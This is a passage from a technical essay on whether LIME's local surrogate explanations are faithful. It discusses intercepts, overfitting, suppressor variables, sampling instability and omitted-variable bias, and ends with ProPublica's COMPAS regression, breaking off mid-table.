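For a single class, LIME fits a separate surrogate to each of the 10,000 test images of digits. Each surrogate has 400 weights and an intercept, so LIME uses about 4 million numbers to reproduce 10,000 outputs. Setting each intercept to the network's output for that image and every weight to zero would also reproduce all 10,000. If the outputs were shuffled at random among the images, new intercepts would reproduce them just as well. By contrast, a single linear model for all 10,000 images would have an expected R² of only 0.04 on 400 noise features.

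The collection of surrogates then works like a lookup table. If the surrogate for one image were applied to the next, it would return the first image's class, which would be right about one time in ten. LIME never reuses a surrogate this way, because it queries the network again and fits a new surrogate for each image.

LIME is meant to describe a model locally when no simple rule describes it everywhere, so it would be unfair to call this overfitting. A surrogate can work well near its own instance and be useless elsewhere. But a low error over the whole test set is not evidence that the features predict the network's outputs. That would require the same weights, or at least related ones, to work on more than one instance.

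### Where the neighbours come from

The mechanism depends on how LIME obtained its neighbours. There are two main possibilities, apart from the degenerate case where x changes but the network's input stays fixed, so the intercept matches the prediction exactly.

In the usual procedure, LIME alters the image being explained, and noise enters only when it fits the surrogate. The neighbours are therefore close to the instance in C, so the network gives many of them the same class, which the intercept reproduces. The number of neighbours affects how much noise the weights pick up, but the surrogate can predict the class correctly without the weights.

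The other possibility is that the neighbours were other images from the dataset, chosen or weighted by distance in the noisy features. This is consistent with the published formula, which measures distance between interpretable features. Under heavy noise, an image that is close in these features is no more likely than any other to show the same digit. About a tenth of the neighbours belong to each class, so the intercept is about 0.1 for every class and can't distinguish the right one. The surrogate can return the right class only if the points it was fitted to included the explained instance and the network's output for it.

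Including it can be enough. The value that a least-squares fit returns at one of its own points is a blend,

fitted value = h · (the point's own output) + (1 − h) · (prediction from a fit without that point)

where h, the leverage, averages (p + 1)/n when all points have equal weight. With 400 noise features and 5,000 equally weighted points, h is about 0.08. The network's output then adds only 0.08 to the score of the right class, which is no more than the random variation in the scores, and the surrogates would choose the wrong digit about two times in three. With 500 points h is 0.80, and they would almost always choose the same digit as the network.

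LIME's kernel makes this much easier. At the default width of 15, the explained instance has a weight of 1 and a typical neighbour with standardised noise features has a weight of 0.03, so the instance counts as much as 34 neighbours. Even with 5,000 neighbours, this weighting raises h to about 0.75, and the surrogates would return the network's digit nearly every time.

The effect is stronger still if the noise makes the features larger and nobody rescales them afterwards. The average squared distance between two standardised images of 400 pixels is 800. Noise adds to every pixel difference, so the distance grows while the kernel width stays at 15:

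| Noise level | Average squared distance | Typical weight of a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| no noise | 800 | 0.03 |
| 0 dB | 1,600 | 0.0008 |
| −10 dB | 8,800 | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| −20 dB | 80,800 | 10⁻¹⁵⁶ |

At 0 dB, 5,000 neighbours together have a weight of roughly 4, against 1 for the instance. At −10 dB and below, the instance is effectively the only point left. LIME then fits the surrogate to a single prediction and, with any ridge penalty, the intercept matches that prediction and the feature weights go to zero. More noise would therefore improve the surrogate's match with the network. Gaudel et al. probably met the same effect when they explained their random forest with a kernel width of 0.1 and got a weight of zero for every feature.

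LIME's error stayed near 1% as the noise increased, so each fit must have included the explained image or altered copies of it. Surrogates fitted only to other images would have got about 90% of the digits wrong under heavy noise.

In the experiment with missing features, Al-Shedivat and colleagues reduced the number of features towards zero, and LIME's error still didn't rise. If 4 of the 400 pixels remain, the surrogate has only 4 weights and an intercept. With 500 neighbours, 4 noise features would explain less than 1% of the variation, so an excess of weights can't account for the good match. Four clean pixels contain some information about the digit, but far too little to identify it with 99% accuracy. The remaining explanation is the intercept, fitted to copies of the image or to a neighbourhood that the instance dominates.

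The intercept is the most likely explanation for at least part of the published result. Overfitting through too many weights may have contributed where there were many noisy features and few neighbours. If the surrogates matched the predictions mainly through the intercept, they returned the right class for a legitimate reason, and "overfits" is the wrong word. Either way, the low error doesn't show whether the features matter. Someone with LIME's output could distinguish the two explanations by looking at the intercepts and testing the surrogates on held-out neighbours.

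### When a local explanation carries over to new points

Li and colleagues developed a theory of overfitting for local explanations. Its starting point is a distinction that Al-Shedivat and colleagues didn't draw. If an explainer draws its neighbours from a known distribution, such as a bell curve around the instance, and can query the model as often as it likes, then overfitting is only a matter of budget. More neighbours will cure it. Li and colleagues put LIME in this group and regard the question of generalisation there as uninteresting. (They write that the error can become arbitrarily small with enough points, which is true of the gap between the surrogate and the best linear fit. If the model curves, the best linear fit still has an error of its own.)

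Explainers that reuse one finite dataset, by contrast, can run out of neighbours. MAPLE, for example, fits all its surrogates to the same recorded examples and changes only how it weights them for each instance, so it can't add new examples from the real world. LIME would have the same problem if its features came from a separate source, like the household survey in Uganda, because every new neighbour would require another set of interviews.

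**Measuring fidelity.** The usual measure is neighbourhood fidelity (NF). It takes an instance x from the data, fits a surrogate g_x there, and averages the squared error on points x′ nearby:

NF = average over x, then over x′ near x, of (f(x′) − g_x(x′))²

Despite the name, lower is better. Li and colleagues swap the two roles to get mirrored neighbourhood fidelity (MNF), in which the surrogate comes from a nearby point and has to predict the model's output at the real instance:

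MNF = average over x, then over x′ near x, of (f(x) − g_x′(x))²

Both are averages over a whole distribution, not over the sample used for fitting. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, similarly defines its fidelity error as an expected loss over the entire neighbourhood distribution. It uses this error because a more direct measure of relevance, which considers only points where the explanation gives the same score as at the instance, is too hard to compute. An in-sample R² estimates fidelity in this sense, but greatly overestimates it when the surrogate has too many weights.

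The swap in MNF matters because it tests surrogates on realistic data. Li and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = x₁ − βx₁x₂², where β is large and x₂ is zero in all real data, so the model's output on real data is x₁. But if the neighbours are drawn from a standard normal distribution for both features, the best linear fit gives x₁ a weight of 1 − β, or −9 when β = 10, because the surrogate is fitted to the model's outputs on inputs that never occur. Fitting only to real data gives the correct weight of 1.

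**The bound.** For a fixed model and a sample of m instances, Li and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test MNF ≤ train MNF + 8B · ρ · R · ln m + √(ln(1/δ) / m)

for every possible set of surrogates. Here B is a limit on the size of the outputs. R is the Rademacher complexity of the linear models, which measures how well they can match random plus and minus signs on the sample. In other words, it measures their ability to fit noise, which p/(n − 1) also did above. It usually falls in proportion to 1/√m.

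The remaining factor, ρ, which Li and colleagues call the disjointedness factor, accounts for having a separate surrogate at every point. It is 1 when all the neighbourhoods are identical, so that there is effectively only one surrogate, and √m when no two neighbourhoods overlap. In a simplified case where each neighbourhood covers the same share of the data, ρ is one over the square root of that share, so it is 10 when each neighbourhood holds 1% of the data. When no neighbourhoods overlap, the √m in ρ cancels the 1/√m in R. More data then no longer improves the bound, because each new instance adds a new surrogate, as in the lookup table.

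The bound can be far too loose to use. For 10,000 digits with 400 standardised pixels each, and weights whose summed squares have a square root of at most 0.1, R is about 0.1 × 20 / 100 = 0.02. With B = 1, the middle term is 8 × 0.02 × 9.2, or about 1.5, even in the best case of ρ = 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Li and colleagues warn that practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap on images and the bound becomes trivial.

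They also note that the bound concerns the average over instances, so an individual explanation may generalise badly. The surrogates must be fitted to data that wasn't used to train the model. Existing explainers don't minimise the training MNF directly, so the result applies to them only indirectly. An earlier bound in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* instead assumed that the model's variance within each neighbourhood is limited.

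Li and colleagues tested the theory on several public regression datasets with far fewer features than an image has. They trained neural networks, some with a penalty that makes a network easier to approximate locally. They split the original test data in half, fitted linear surrogates on one half and measured MNF on the other. They varied the neighbourhood width from the smallest distance between two examples to half the largest such distance.

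As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the data used for fitting always rose, as expected when a linear model has to fit a larger region. The error on new data fell over some range of widths, and the gap between the two errors shrank in most of the plots, as the theory predicts. So on these datasets, the narrowest neighbourhood gave the best fit by the usual standard, but a wider one gave surrogates that predicted the model better at new points. At some widths, ρ also grew only like m^0.2, well below the worst case of m^0.5, without a sharp rise in the error.

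These results support the advice not to make neighbourhoods too narrow when data is limited. They apply only partly to noisy features, because in this theory the surrogate and the model use the same input x. In the experiments by Al-Shedivat and colleagues, the model used a clean input that the surrogate did not have.

A low MNF on new data does not rule out the possibility that the intercept alone produces the match either. A constant surrogate for a flat model has almost no error on old or new points. The weights can also be wrong. Li and colleagues extend their example with a third feature, x₃, that always equals x₁ in real data. The surrogates x₁, x₃ and −x₁ + 2x₃ then have identical errors on all real data, even though the model ignores x₃. They conclude that MNF explanations are not designed to identify what the model uses for its decision.

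## What it means for features to be noisy

The case against trusting LIME's fit depends on the damaged features carrying little signal. How well that holds depends on what "noisy" means. A noisy feature may be a poor measurement of something informative, or it may be accurate but unrelated to the label, and the model may need it anyway. LIME also draws its altered copies at random, so the weights can change between runs even when nothing is wrong with the features.

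### Many poor measurements of one signal

When Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise, each pixel became a poor measurement of its true shade. At −30 dB, the noise has 1,000 times the power of the signal, so one noisy pixel explains about 0.1% (1/1,001) of the variance in its true value. But 400 such pixels together can retain much more information than any single one.

Suppose that all 400 pixels were copies of a single signal, each with its own independent noise. Averaging m copies leaves the signal as it is and divides the power of the noise by m. If N is the power of the noise relative to the signal, the average explains this share of the signal's variance:

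m / (m + N)

| SNR | One copy | 400 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 50% | 99.8% |
| −10 dB | 9% | 98% |
| −20 dB | 1% | 80% |
| −30 dB | 0.1% | 29% |

This is an idealised upper limit, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike but the top of a digit is not a copy of the bottom. If the 400 pixels formed 40 groups of ten identical pixels, each group would retain only 9% of its signal at −20 dB and 1% at −30 dB.

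Even the most favorable case, 400 noisy copies of one signal, can't explain LIME's results at −30 dB. If that signal were the label itself, +1 or −1, the average of the copies would have noise with a standard deviation of √(1,000/400), or about 1.6, and guessing the label from the average's sign would fail 26% of the time. LIME's surrogates got about 1% of the digits wrong, with ten classes to choose from, so the right answers must have come from the network's outputs. At −20 dB the same guess would fail only about 2% of the time, so the argument there also depends on the fact that real pixels are far from being copies.

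For the film reviews, the answer depends even more on how much the features overlap. At −20 dB, the heaviest noise in that experiment, 2,000 copies of one signal would together retain 95% of it. If the 2,000 words were independent within each class, the noise would make the gap between positive and negative reviews about ten times smaller relative to the spread. A linear classifier's error would then rise from 13.3% to about 46%, which is little better than guessing. This calculation assumes that the classifier's scores follow a bell curve and that the noise is set separately for each word. Real reviews fall between the two cases, probably much closer to the second, since most words are only weakly related.

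So the premise is sound at the lowest signal-to-noise ratios but doubtful at −10 dB. It may hold better within a neighbourhood than across the dataset, because the altered copies of one image can vary less than different images do. If the copies' spread is a quarter of the dataset's, the signal has a sixteenth of the power, and a ratio of −10 dB falls to −22 dB.

Measurement noise also changes the weights. Take a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and neighbours in which both features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Add noise with a variance of 1 to x₁ only. With plenty of neighbours, the least-squares weights satisfy

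2w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0.8

which gives w₁ = 0.26 and w₂ = 0.59, with an R² of 0.74. The surrogate gives the ignored feature more than twice the weight of the one the model uses, because x₂ is now the cleaner guide to the true x₁. With the same noise on both features, the weights are 0.40 and 0.24. The order is right again, but x₂ still gets a good deal of weight. More neighbours don't help in either case, since these are already the best weights for predicting the model's output from noisy features.

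### A feature unrelated to the label that the model needs

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let e be a random disturbance that has nothing to do with y. There are two features:

x₁ = y + e

x₂ = e

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the label y exactly. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ is uncorrelated with y and therefore with the model's output. Someone who checked the features one at a time would discard x₂ as noise, and the model could then no longer recover y exactly. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable because it lets the model remove a disturbance from another feature.

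If e has a variance of 1,000, x₁ is at −30 dB. On its own, x₁ explains 0.1% of the variance of y and x₂ explains none, but together they explain all of it. Conversely, 400 measurements that all contained the same disturbance would together explain only 0.1%, because averaging them would not reduce the disturbance. The signal-to-noise ratios of single features therefore don't determine how well a set of features can predict the label.

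*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. Suppose a marker in the body reveals a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A weight on sex then correctly describes the model, but a clinician might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

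To see how explanation methods handle such features, the same researchers created 100 datasets of 1,000 artificial images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left, while a disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the images and evaluated each explanation method by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen class-related pixel a larger score than a randomly chosen unrelated one. Random scores would get an AUROC of 0.5. LIME's median stayed at around 0.6 even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, while the best methods came close to 1.

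This result doesn't show that LIME misdescribed the classifiers. A classifier can use the upper right to subtract the disturbance from the upper left, and an explanation of the classifier should then give weight to both. The benchmark counts the weight on the upper right as a mistake because it treats only features statistically associated with the label as important. Wilming and colleagues defend this definition by arguing that people assume such an association when told a feature is important. Their argument is reasonable, because Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME with the example of a patient whose sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and suggested that a doctor could use this explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction.

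Two years later, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived what various methods return for two features with Gaussian noise. Only x₁ depends on the label, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ has a correlation c, and standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α · c · s₁/s₂

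where α just scales the weights to a standard length. For c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values that they use in one of their figures, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor gets slightly more weight than the only feature with information about the label. It deserves a large weight, too, since the best error is about 13% with x₁ alone and 3% with both features. In other cases, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large.

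LIME's surrogate for a linear model has weights proportional to the model's own, so LIME also gives importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues show that SHAP, integrated gradients, permutation importance and several other methods do the same. The methods that give it none use the correlations in the data. One, the linear activation pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. For x₁ = y + e and x₂ = e, the weights are (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Both are correct, but the weights describe how the output changes when one feature changes and the other stays fixed, while the pattern describes how each feature varies with the output in the data. The analysis covers only linear models, and its suppressor is completely unrelated to the label, which Wilming and colleagues don't expect of real suppressors.

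Confusing the two questions can have practical consequences. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that an explanation of how to change a prediction may include changing a suppressor, even though this can have no effect on the real outcome. It also notes that a model may use an attribute only to remove variation related to that attribute from other informative variables. A weight on sex, for instance, would not by itself show that a model treats women worse.

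The noise that Al-Shedivat and colleagues added to the features can't help a surrogate the way a suppressor can. They added it after the network had received its clean input, so it doesn't affect the network's output. If they drew it independently, it doesn't affect any other feature either, so the surrogate can't use it to cancel anything. The noise and a suppressor may both have zero correlation with the label, but only a weight on the suppressor can be correct.

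### Weights that change from run to run

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same instance use different copies and can return different weights. The 2021 survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports an existing distinction between this randomness and two other sources of uncertainty: how close to the instance LIME samples, and how explanations vary across data points. Of the three, only the randomness changes the weights when LIME is rerun on the same instance with the same settings.

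The size of the effect follows from ordinary regression theory. If a word is present in about half of the copies, its weight varies between runs with a standard deviation of roughly

2s / √n

where s is the surrogate's typical error and n is the effective number of copies. With s = 0.1, this is 0.003 for 5,000 copies and 0.02 for 100. A weight of 0.30 is safe either way. A true weight of 0.01 would have the wrong sign in about 31% of runs with 100 copies, and almost never with 5,000.

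The formula contains s because a linear surrogate can't describe everything the complex model does, even though the model is usually not random. What the surrogate leaves out depends on which copies it gets, so different runs return different weights. If the model were exactly linear in the words, s would be zero and every run with enough copies would return the same weights.

A narrow kernel makes the weights less stable by reducing the effective number of copies. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found this at a kernel width of 0.25.

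Researchers have proposed several remedies. According to Khadka and colleagues, GLIME builds the kernel weights into the sampling, which helps the surrogate's weights converge faster. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list DLIME, which chooses neighbours deterministically instead of sampling at random, and BayLIME, which combines the samples with prior beliefs about the weights and can introduce bias if those beliefs are wrong.

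ABLE instead starts with random points near the instance and pushes each one until the model's prediction changes, then back until the original prediction returns. It then fits a linear classifier to the resulting pairs of points, which lie on either side of the decision boundary. Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets with three kinds of neural network, making 18 combinations. It had the highest fidelity in 16 of them and the best stability in 12. The researchers also mention four ties with the best competing method. They tried four versions of ABLE on every combination, which gave it more chances to come first if they counted the best version each time. ABLE's explanation describes the nearest stretch of the boundary, which may be far from the instance, while LIME's describes the model's behaviour around the instance.

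Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure stability by the average cosine similarity between the weights from different runs, which is 1 if all the weight vectors point in the same direction. This average can be high even when much of the feature ranking is random. Suppose that ten features have true weights of 0.30, −0.20 and eight zeros, and that each estimate varies by 0.02. The expected similarity is about 0.13 / (0.13 + 10 × 0.02²), or 0.97, but the features ranked third to tenth are in a different order each time. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also measure regularity, which compares an explanation with those of nearby real instances.

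Stable weights can still be wrong. In the earlier example with noise on x₁, using more neighbours would make the weights of 0.26 and 0.59 more stable, but they wouldn't describe the model any better. A deterministic method returns the same weights every time, even if it uses too few neighbours and has fitted noise.

### What the weights converge to

If LIME draws enough copies, the sampling noise disappears. Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg worked out the weights that remain, first for linear models in *Explaining the Explainer* and then for almost any model in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Their formulas show that the weight of an on-off feature is the model's average output over the copies where the feature is on, minus its average over the copies where it is off, with every copy weighted by the kernel.

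The film review from the first example follows this rule. With "gripping" present, the weighted average output is (0.58 + 0.5 × 0.84) / 1.5, or about 0.67. Without it, the average is (0.5 × 0.34 + 0.25 × 0.42) / 0.75, or about 0.37. The difference is 0.30, which matches the weight from least squares.

Now suppose the review also contains "Tuesday", a word the classifier ignores. LIME deletes it at random, independently of the other words, so the copies with and without it have the same mix of other words. The average output is the same in both groups, so "Tuesday" gets a weight of zero. The main qualification to the claim that LIME overfits is that, with enough copies, it gives no weight to features the model ignores, however complicated the model is.

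For tabular data, where an interpretable feature is on if a value falls in the same bin as the instance's, the result in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* requires that

- LIME draws each feature independently of the others, as its default implementation does;
- the kernel doesn't link the features, which the default kernel also satisfies;
- the fit uses plain least squares, without feature selection or a penalty;
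- the model's output is bounded, and the instance lies within the range of the bins.

The condition about penalties is mostly harmless. The default implementation uses a ridge penalty of 1 and 5,000 copies, and Garreau and von Luxburg found no visible difference from least squares at ordinary kernel widths. In their plots, the penalty began to have a visible effect when it reached 1,000.

It is less clear how many copies are enough. The theorem guarantees a total error in the weights below 0.1 with 95% confidence only at about 10²¹ copies, for 13 features with four bins each, the default kernel width and a model with outputs between −1 and 1. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model, with 5,000 copies per run, the weights clustered around the predicted values.

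*Explaining the Explainer* also applies LIME to a model with ten features that uses only two of them, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. Over 20 runs with 10,000 copies each, the weights of the eight unused features were zero apart from sampling noise. The two used features had weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends on them equally strongly. The paper therefore advises against reading much into the size of a weight. In the same analysis, the surrogate's output at the instance generally differed from the model's, even with unlimited copies. LIME found the right features here despite an imperfect fit, unlike the case where it fit noise closely.

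When they changed the kernel width ν from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ disappeared, although the model hadn't changed. The rule about averages explains how this can happen. Suppose that a model's output rises by 1 for each unit of some feature, that LIME samples this feature from a standard bell curve, and that the instance has the value 0.432. With four bins, its bin runs from 0 to 0.67. LIME's weight is then the average of the feature inside the bin minus its average outside:

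| Kernel width ν | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | LIME's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.15 |

These values follow from the formula in *Explaining the Explainer*, where the kernel is exp(−D²/2ν²). As the kernel narrows, the weighted copies gather around the instance. At ν = 0.53 they are centred on the middle of the bin, so the copies outside it are equally far above and below, and the two averages are equal. At ν = 0.3 most of the weight outside the bin is on higher values, and LIME gives a negative weight to a feature that raises the model's output. More copies would only make these weights more precise. A weight of zero is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model ignores a feature, because with enough copies a feature that matters can also get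 zero, just as an ignored one does. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that weights can also cancel out in the default implementation, and that explanations of tree-based models can contain misleading artefacts.

Related work covers LIME's other common uses, text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a formula for the weights of words when LIME uses many altered copies of the text, and finds that these weights make sense for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the weight of an image patch is similar to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients score each pixel by adding up the model's sensitivity to it along a path from a blank image to the real one.

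Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) point out in *CHILLI* that drawing each feature independently can produce unrealistic data, such as a city with a growing population and falling congestion when the two normally rise together. The model's training data may have contained nothing similar, so its output there may be meaningless. They propose creating copies by moving the instance part of the way towards real examples, which keeps more of the relationships between features. But then copies with a feature the model ignores no longer have the same mix of other features as copies without it, so the argument that gave "Tuesday" a weight of zero fails. The ignored feature can get a nonzero weight because it correlates with a feature the model uses, particularly if the surrogate can't represent the used feature's effect properly.

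The rule also suggests that if every altered copy of an image gets fresh noise, independent of the network's output, LIME's weight for a pure-noise feature goes to zero as the number of copies increases. This is because the network's average output is the same at every value of that feature. A noisy pixel that still carries some signal keeps a reduced weight. With enough copies per image, the surrogates in the noise experiment would have had tiny weights, and their predictions would have come almost entirely from the intercept.

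### Why this doesn't extend to separate data

Garreau and von Luxburg assume that the model receives the same sampled values that LIME uses to compute its interpretable features. LIME can then change one feature, sample the others at random and query the model on the result. It can't do this for the satellite images and household surveys from Uganda. All the weights ought to be zero there still, because the classifier ignores every survey answer.

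If the neighbours are other clusters of households, their survey answers are correlated as they are in the country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier uses only roof type and gives a probability of poverty of 0.8 for thatch and 0.3 for metal, and that 80% of the clusters with unburnt-brick walls have thatched roofs, compared with 30% of the others. The average output is then 0.70 for clusters with unburnt-brick walls and 0.45 for those without. A surrogate fitted only to wall type gives these walls a weight of 0.25, and surveying more households would bring the estimate closer to 0.25, not to zero.

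Shuffling the survey answers while leaving the images unchanged would restore the independence that the theory requires. Every weight would then correctly be zero, but the same would be true for any other survey, because the classifier doesn't use survey answers.

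## What it means for features to be incomplete

A surrogate built on incomplete features can fit well without overfitting or relying on its intercept, because the remaining features may contain the missing information. Sometimes they duplicate it. For example, a missing pixel in an image probably has almost the same shade as the one next to it. In other cases, a remaining feature correlates with the missing one but means something else, as postcodes do with income. Least squares treats both cases alike, but the difference matters when interpreting the weights. Weight on the neighbouring pixel still points to the right part of the image, while weight on the postcode may lead people to think the model uses postcodes when it actually uses income.

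### Features that duplicate one another

Suppose that a model's output is a signal, and that each interpretable feature is a copy of this signal plus its own independent noise with the same variance. By the earlier formula for averaging noisy copies, k copies explain this share of the signal's variance:

k / (k + 1)

One copy explains 50%, four explain 80% and nine explain 90%. Losing five of nine copies therefore costs only ten percentage points.

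This matters for the experiment in which Al-Shedivat and colleagues kept a random subset of the features. Imagine that the 400 pixels of a digit formed 40 groups, each with ten noisy copies of one signal:

| Pixels kept | Average share of each signal explained | Chance that a group loses all ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 0 |
| 200 | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 38% | 34% |
| 4 | 5% | 90% |

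If pixels largely duplicate one another, removing half of them at random would hardly reduce the signal, so the assumption that damaged features carry little signal may be false over much of the range. Duplication can't explain the good fit when almost no pixels remain, which is probably due to the intercept. Real pixels and words probably duplicate one another less than in this example, since the contextual explanation networks' errors rose steadily as features were removed.

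Duplication also affects the weights. Least squares gives each of k copies a weight of 1/(k + 1), which is 0.1 for nine copies and 0.2 for four. Removing five of nine copies therefore doubles the weight of each remaining copy, although the model hasn't changed. With nine copies, an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.15 would rank above each copy, even if the copies' shared signal affected the model's predictions far more.

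All of this assumes that the copies rise and fall together in the neighbourhood. They do across real images, but not if LIME changes each feature independently.

### A correlated feature in place of the missing one

Take a model that returns x₁ and a surrogate that has only x₂. Both features have an average of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation in the neighbourhood is 0.9. If the surrogate gives x₂ a weight of w, its expected squared error is

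E(x₁ − w·x₂)² = 1 − 1.8w + w²

The error is smallest at w = 0.9, where it equals 0.19. The surrogate therefore gives x₂ a weight of 0.9 and reaches an R² of 0.81, although the model ignores x₂. If the neighbours come from independent perturbations, the correlation is zero and the error is 1 + w², so the best weight and R² are both zero.

Statisticians call the false weight omitted-variable bias. For a model f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ and a surrogate that has only x₂, least squares gives

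w₂ = β₂ + β₁ · cov(x₁, x₂) / var(x₂)

The first term is the model's own weight on x₂. The rest is the bias, which is the effect of the missing feature multiplied by how much that feature changes, on average, when x₂ rises by one unit. The invented weight of 0.25 for brick walls in Uganda arose this way, because the surrogate had the wall type but not the roof type that the classifier used.

The bias can add to a correct weight or reverse its sign:

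| Model | Weight on x₂, correlation 0.9 | R² | Weight on x₂, independent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 0.4 | 0.46 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

In every row, the better fit comes with the wrong weight. Under independent sampling, a missing feature lowers the fit but leaves the other weights correct, so a low R² is a useful warning that something is missing. With correlated data, the surrogate partly compensates for the missing feature by distorting the other weights, so R² falls less and is a weaker warning.

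Testing the surrogate on new data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. In the first row, its R² would also be 0.81 on new correlated neighbours, because the pattern it fitted is real. Measuring fidelity on held-out points can show that a surrogate has fitted noise, but it can show this bias only if those points break the correlation. On independent perturbations, the same surrogate would have an R² of −0.81.

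### Independent sampling or real data

LIME itself leaves features out when it limits an explanation to ten words. This usually has little effect on the remaining weights, because LIME deletes words independently. In the film review example, a surrogate that has only "gripping" gives it a weight of 0.30, the same as when "overlong" was included, but R² falls from 0.93 to 0.72.

The theory for tabular data is consistent with this. *Explaining the Explainer* finds that, for a linear model, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes with one feature when the others stay fixed. The proportionality factor varies by feature and depends on the bins and the kernel, but not on correlations in the original data.

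Perturbing features independently produces the unrealistic inputs that Anwar and colleagues warn about. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap between them is 0.45 in real data but 1.41 after independent perturbation. This doesn't matter for a linear model, but it may for a neural network.

Independent perturbations are better for finding out which inputs a model uses, as long as its outputs on odd inputs still make sense. Neighbours from real data give a surrogate that predicts the model's outputs better on realistic cases, but its weights are associations and may reflect the effect of a feature missing from the list.

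Often there is no choice, because independent perturbation requires access to the model.

### What drives the COMPAS score

American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now equivant), to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives scores from 1 to 10 using a secret formula, so outside researchers can't change one questionnaire answer and see how the score changes. They can only compare real people's scores with their records.

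In 2016, reporters at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for the logarithm of the odds) to the COMPAS scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the regression predicted whether a defendant's score was low (1 to 4) or higher. It was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, though it was fitted to a whole county's defendants instead of to the neighbourhood of a single case, as in LIME. Its features were race, sex, the number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, whether the person reoffended within two years, and age in three groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45.

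The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61 compared with white defendants. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. The published coefficients give this figure for a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend. His probability of a higher score is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is black. With five prior offences, the probabilities are 45% and 57%, a relative increase of about a quarter.

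In its main article, ProPublica wrote that its regression "isolated the effect of race" from criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. But the same article noted that race is not one of the COMPAS questions. The coefficient on race must therefore come from COMPAS inputs that correlate with race and that the regression lacked or represented badly.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that both problems were present.

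Rudin and colleagues couldn't vary a defendant's age and rerun COMPAS, so they looked at the lowest raw score at each age. COMPAS converts raw scores to a scale from 1 to 10. According to the official guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. The lowest scores should therefore belong to people with no earlier arrests and nothing else that adds risk, and any differences between them should come from age. The missing inputs should contribute nothing to these people's scores, so the comparison doesn't need them.

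These lowest scores fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. They would form a straight line if the score were linear in age, as the guide's formula implies. In the separate score for violent crime, a year of age counted about eight times as much before 22 as after 48.

On this curve, the raw score falls by almost 0.9 points between ages 25 and 45, but ProPublica's regression treats everyone in that range as the same age. Suppose the black defendants in this group were 30 on average and the white defendants 35. (These ages are invented; Rudin and colleagues say only that race correlates with age in the data.) The black defendants' scores would be about 0.25 points higher because of their age, but the regression lacks each defendant's exact age, so it could attribute this difference to race.

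In an earlier preprint with the same title, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) wrongly wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. ProPublica's published table shows that it used three age groups, and in the journal version they criticise those groups instead.

The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, but most assess a defendant's needs and don't affect the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. Rudin and colleagues list 26 items that go into the general risk score, besides the two age variables. They could calculate the 4 on criminal involvement but had no data for the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. They point out that if age correlates with the missing answers, an ordinary regression will use age as a substitute for them and misjudge the role of age. The same can happen with race.

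They then subtracted their age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder, using four kinds of model, from criminal history with and without race:

| | Linear model | Random forest | Boosted trees | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error without race | 0.573 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
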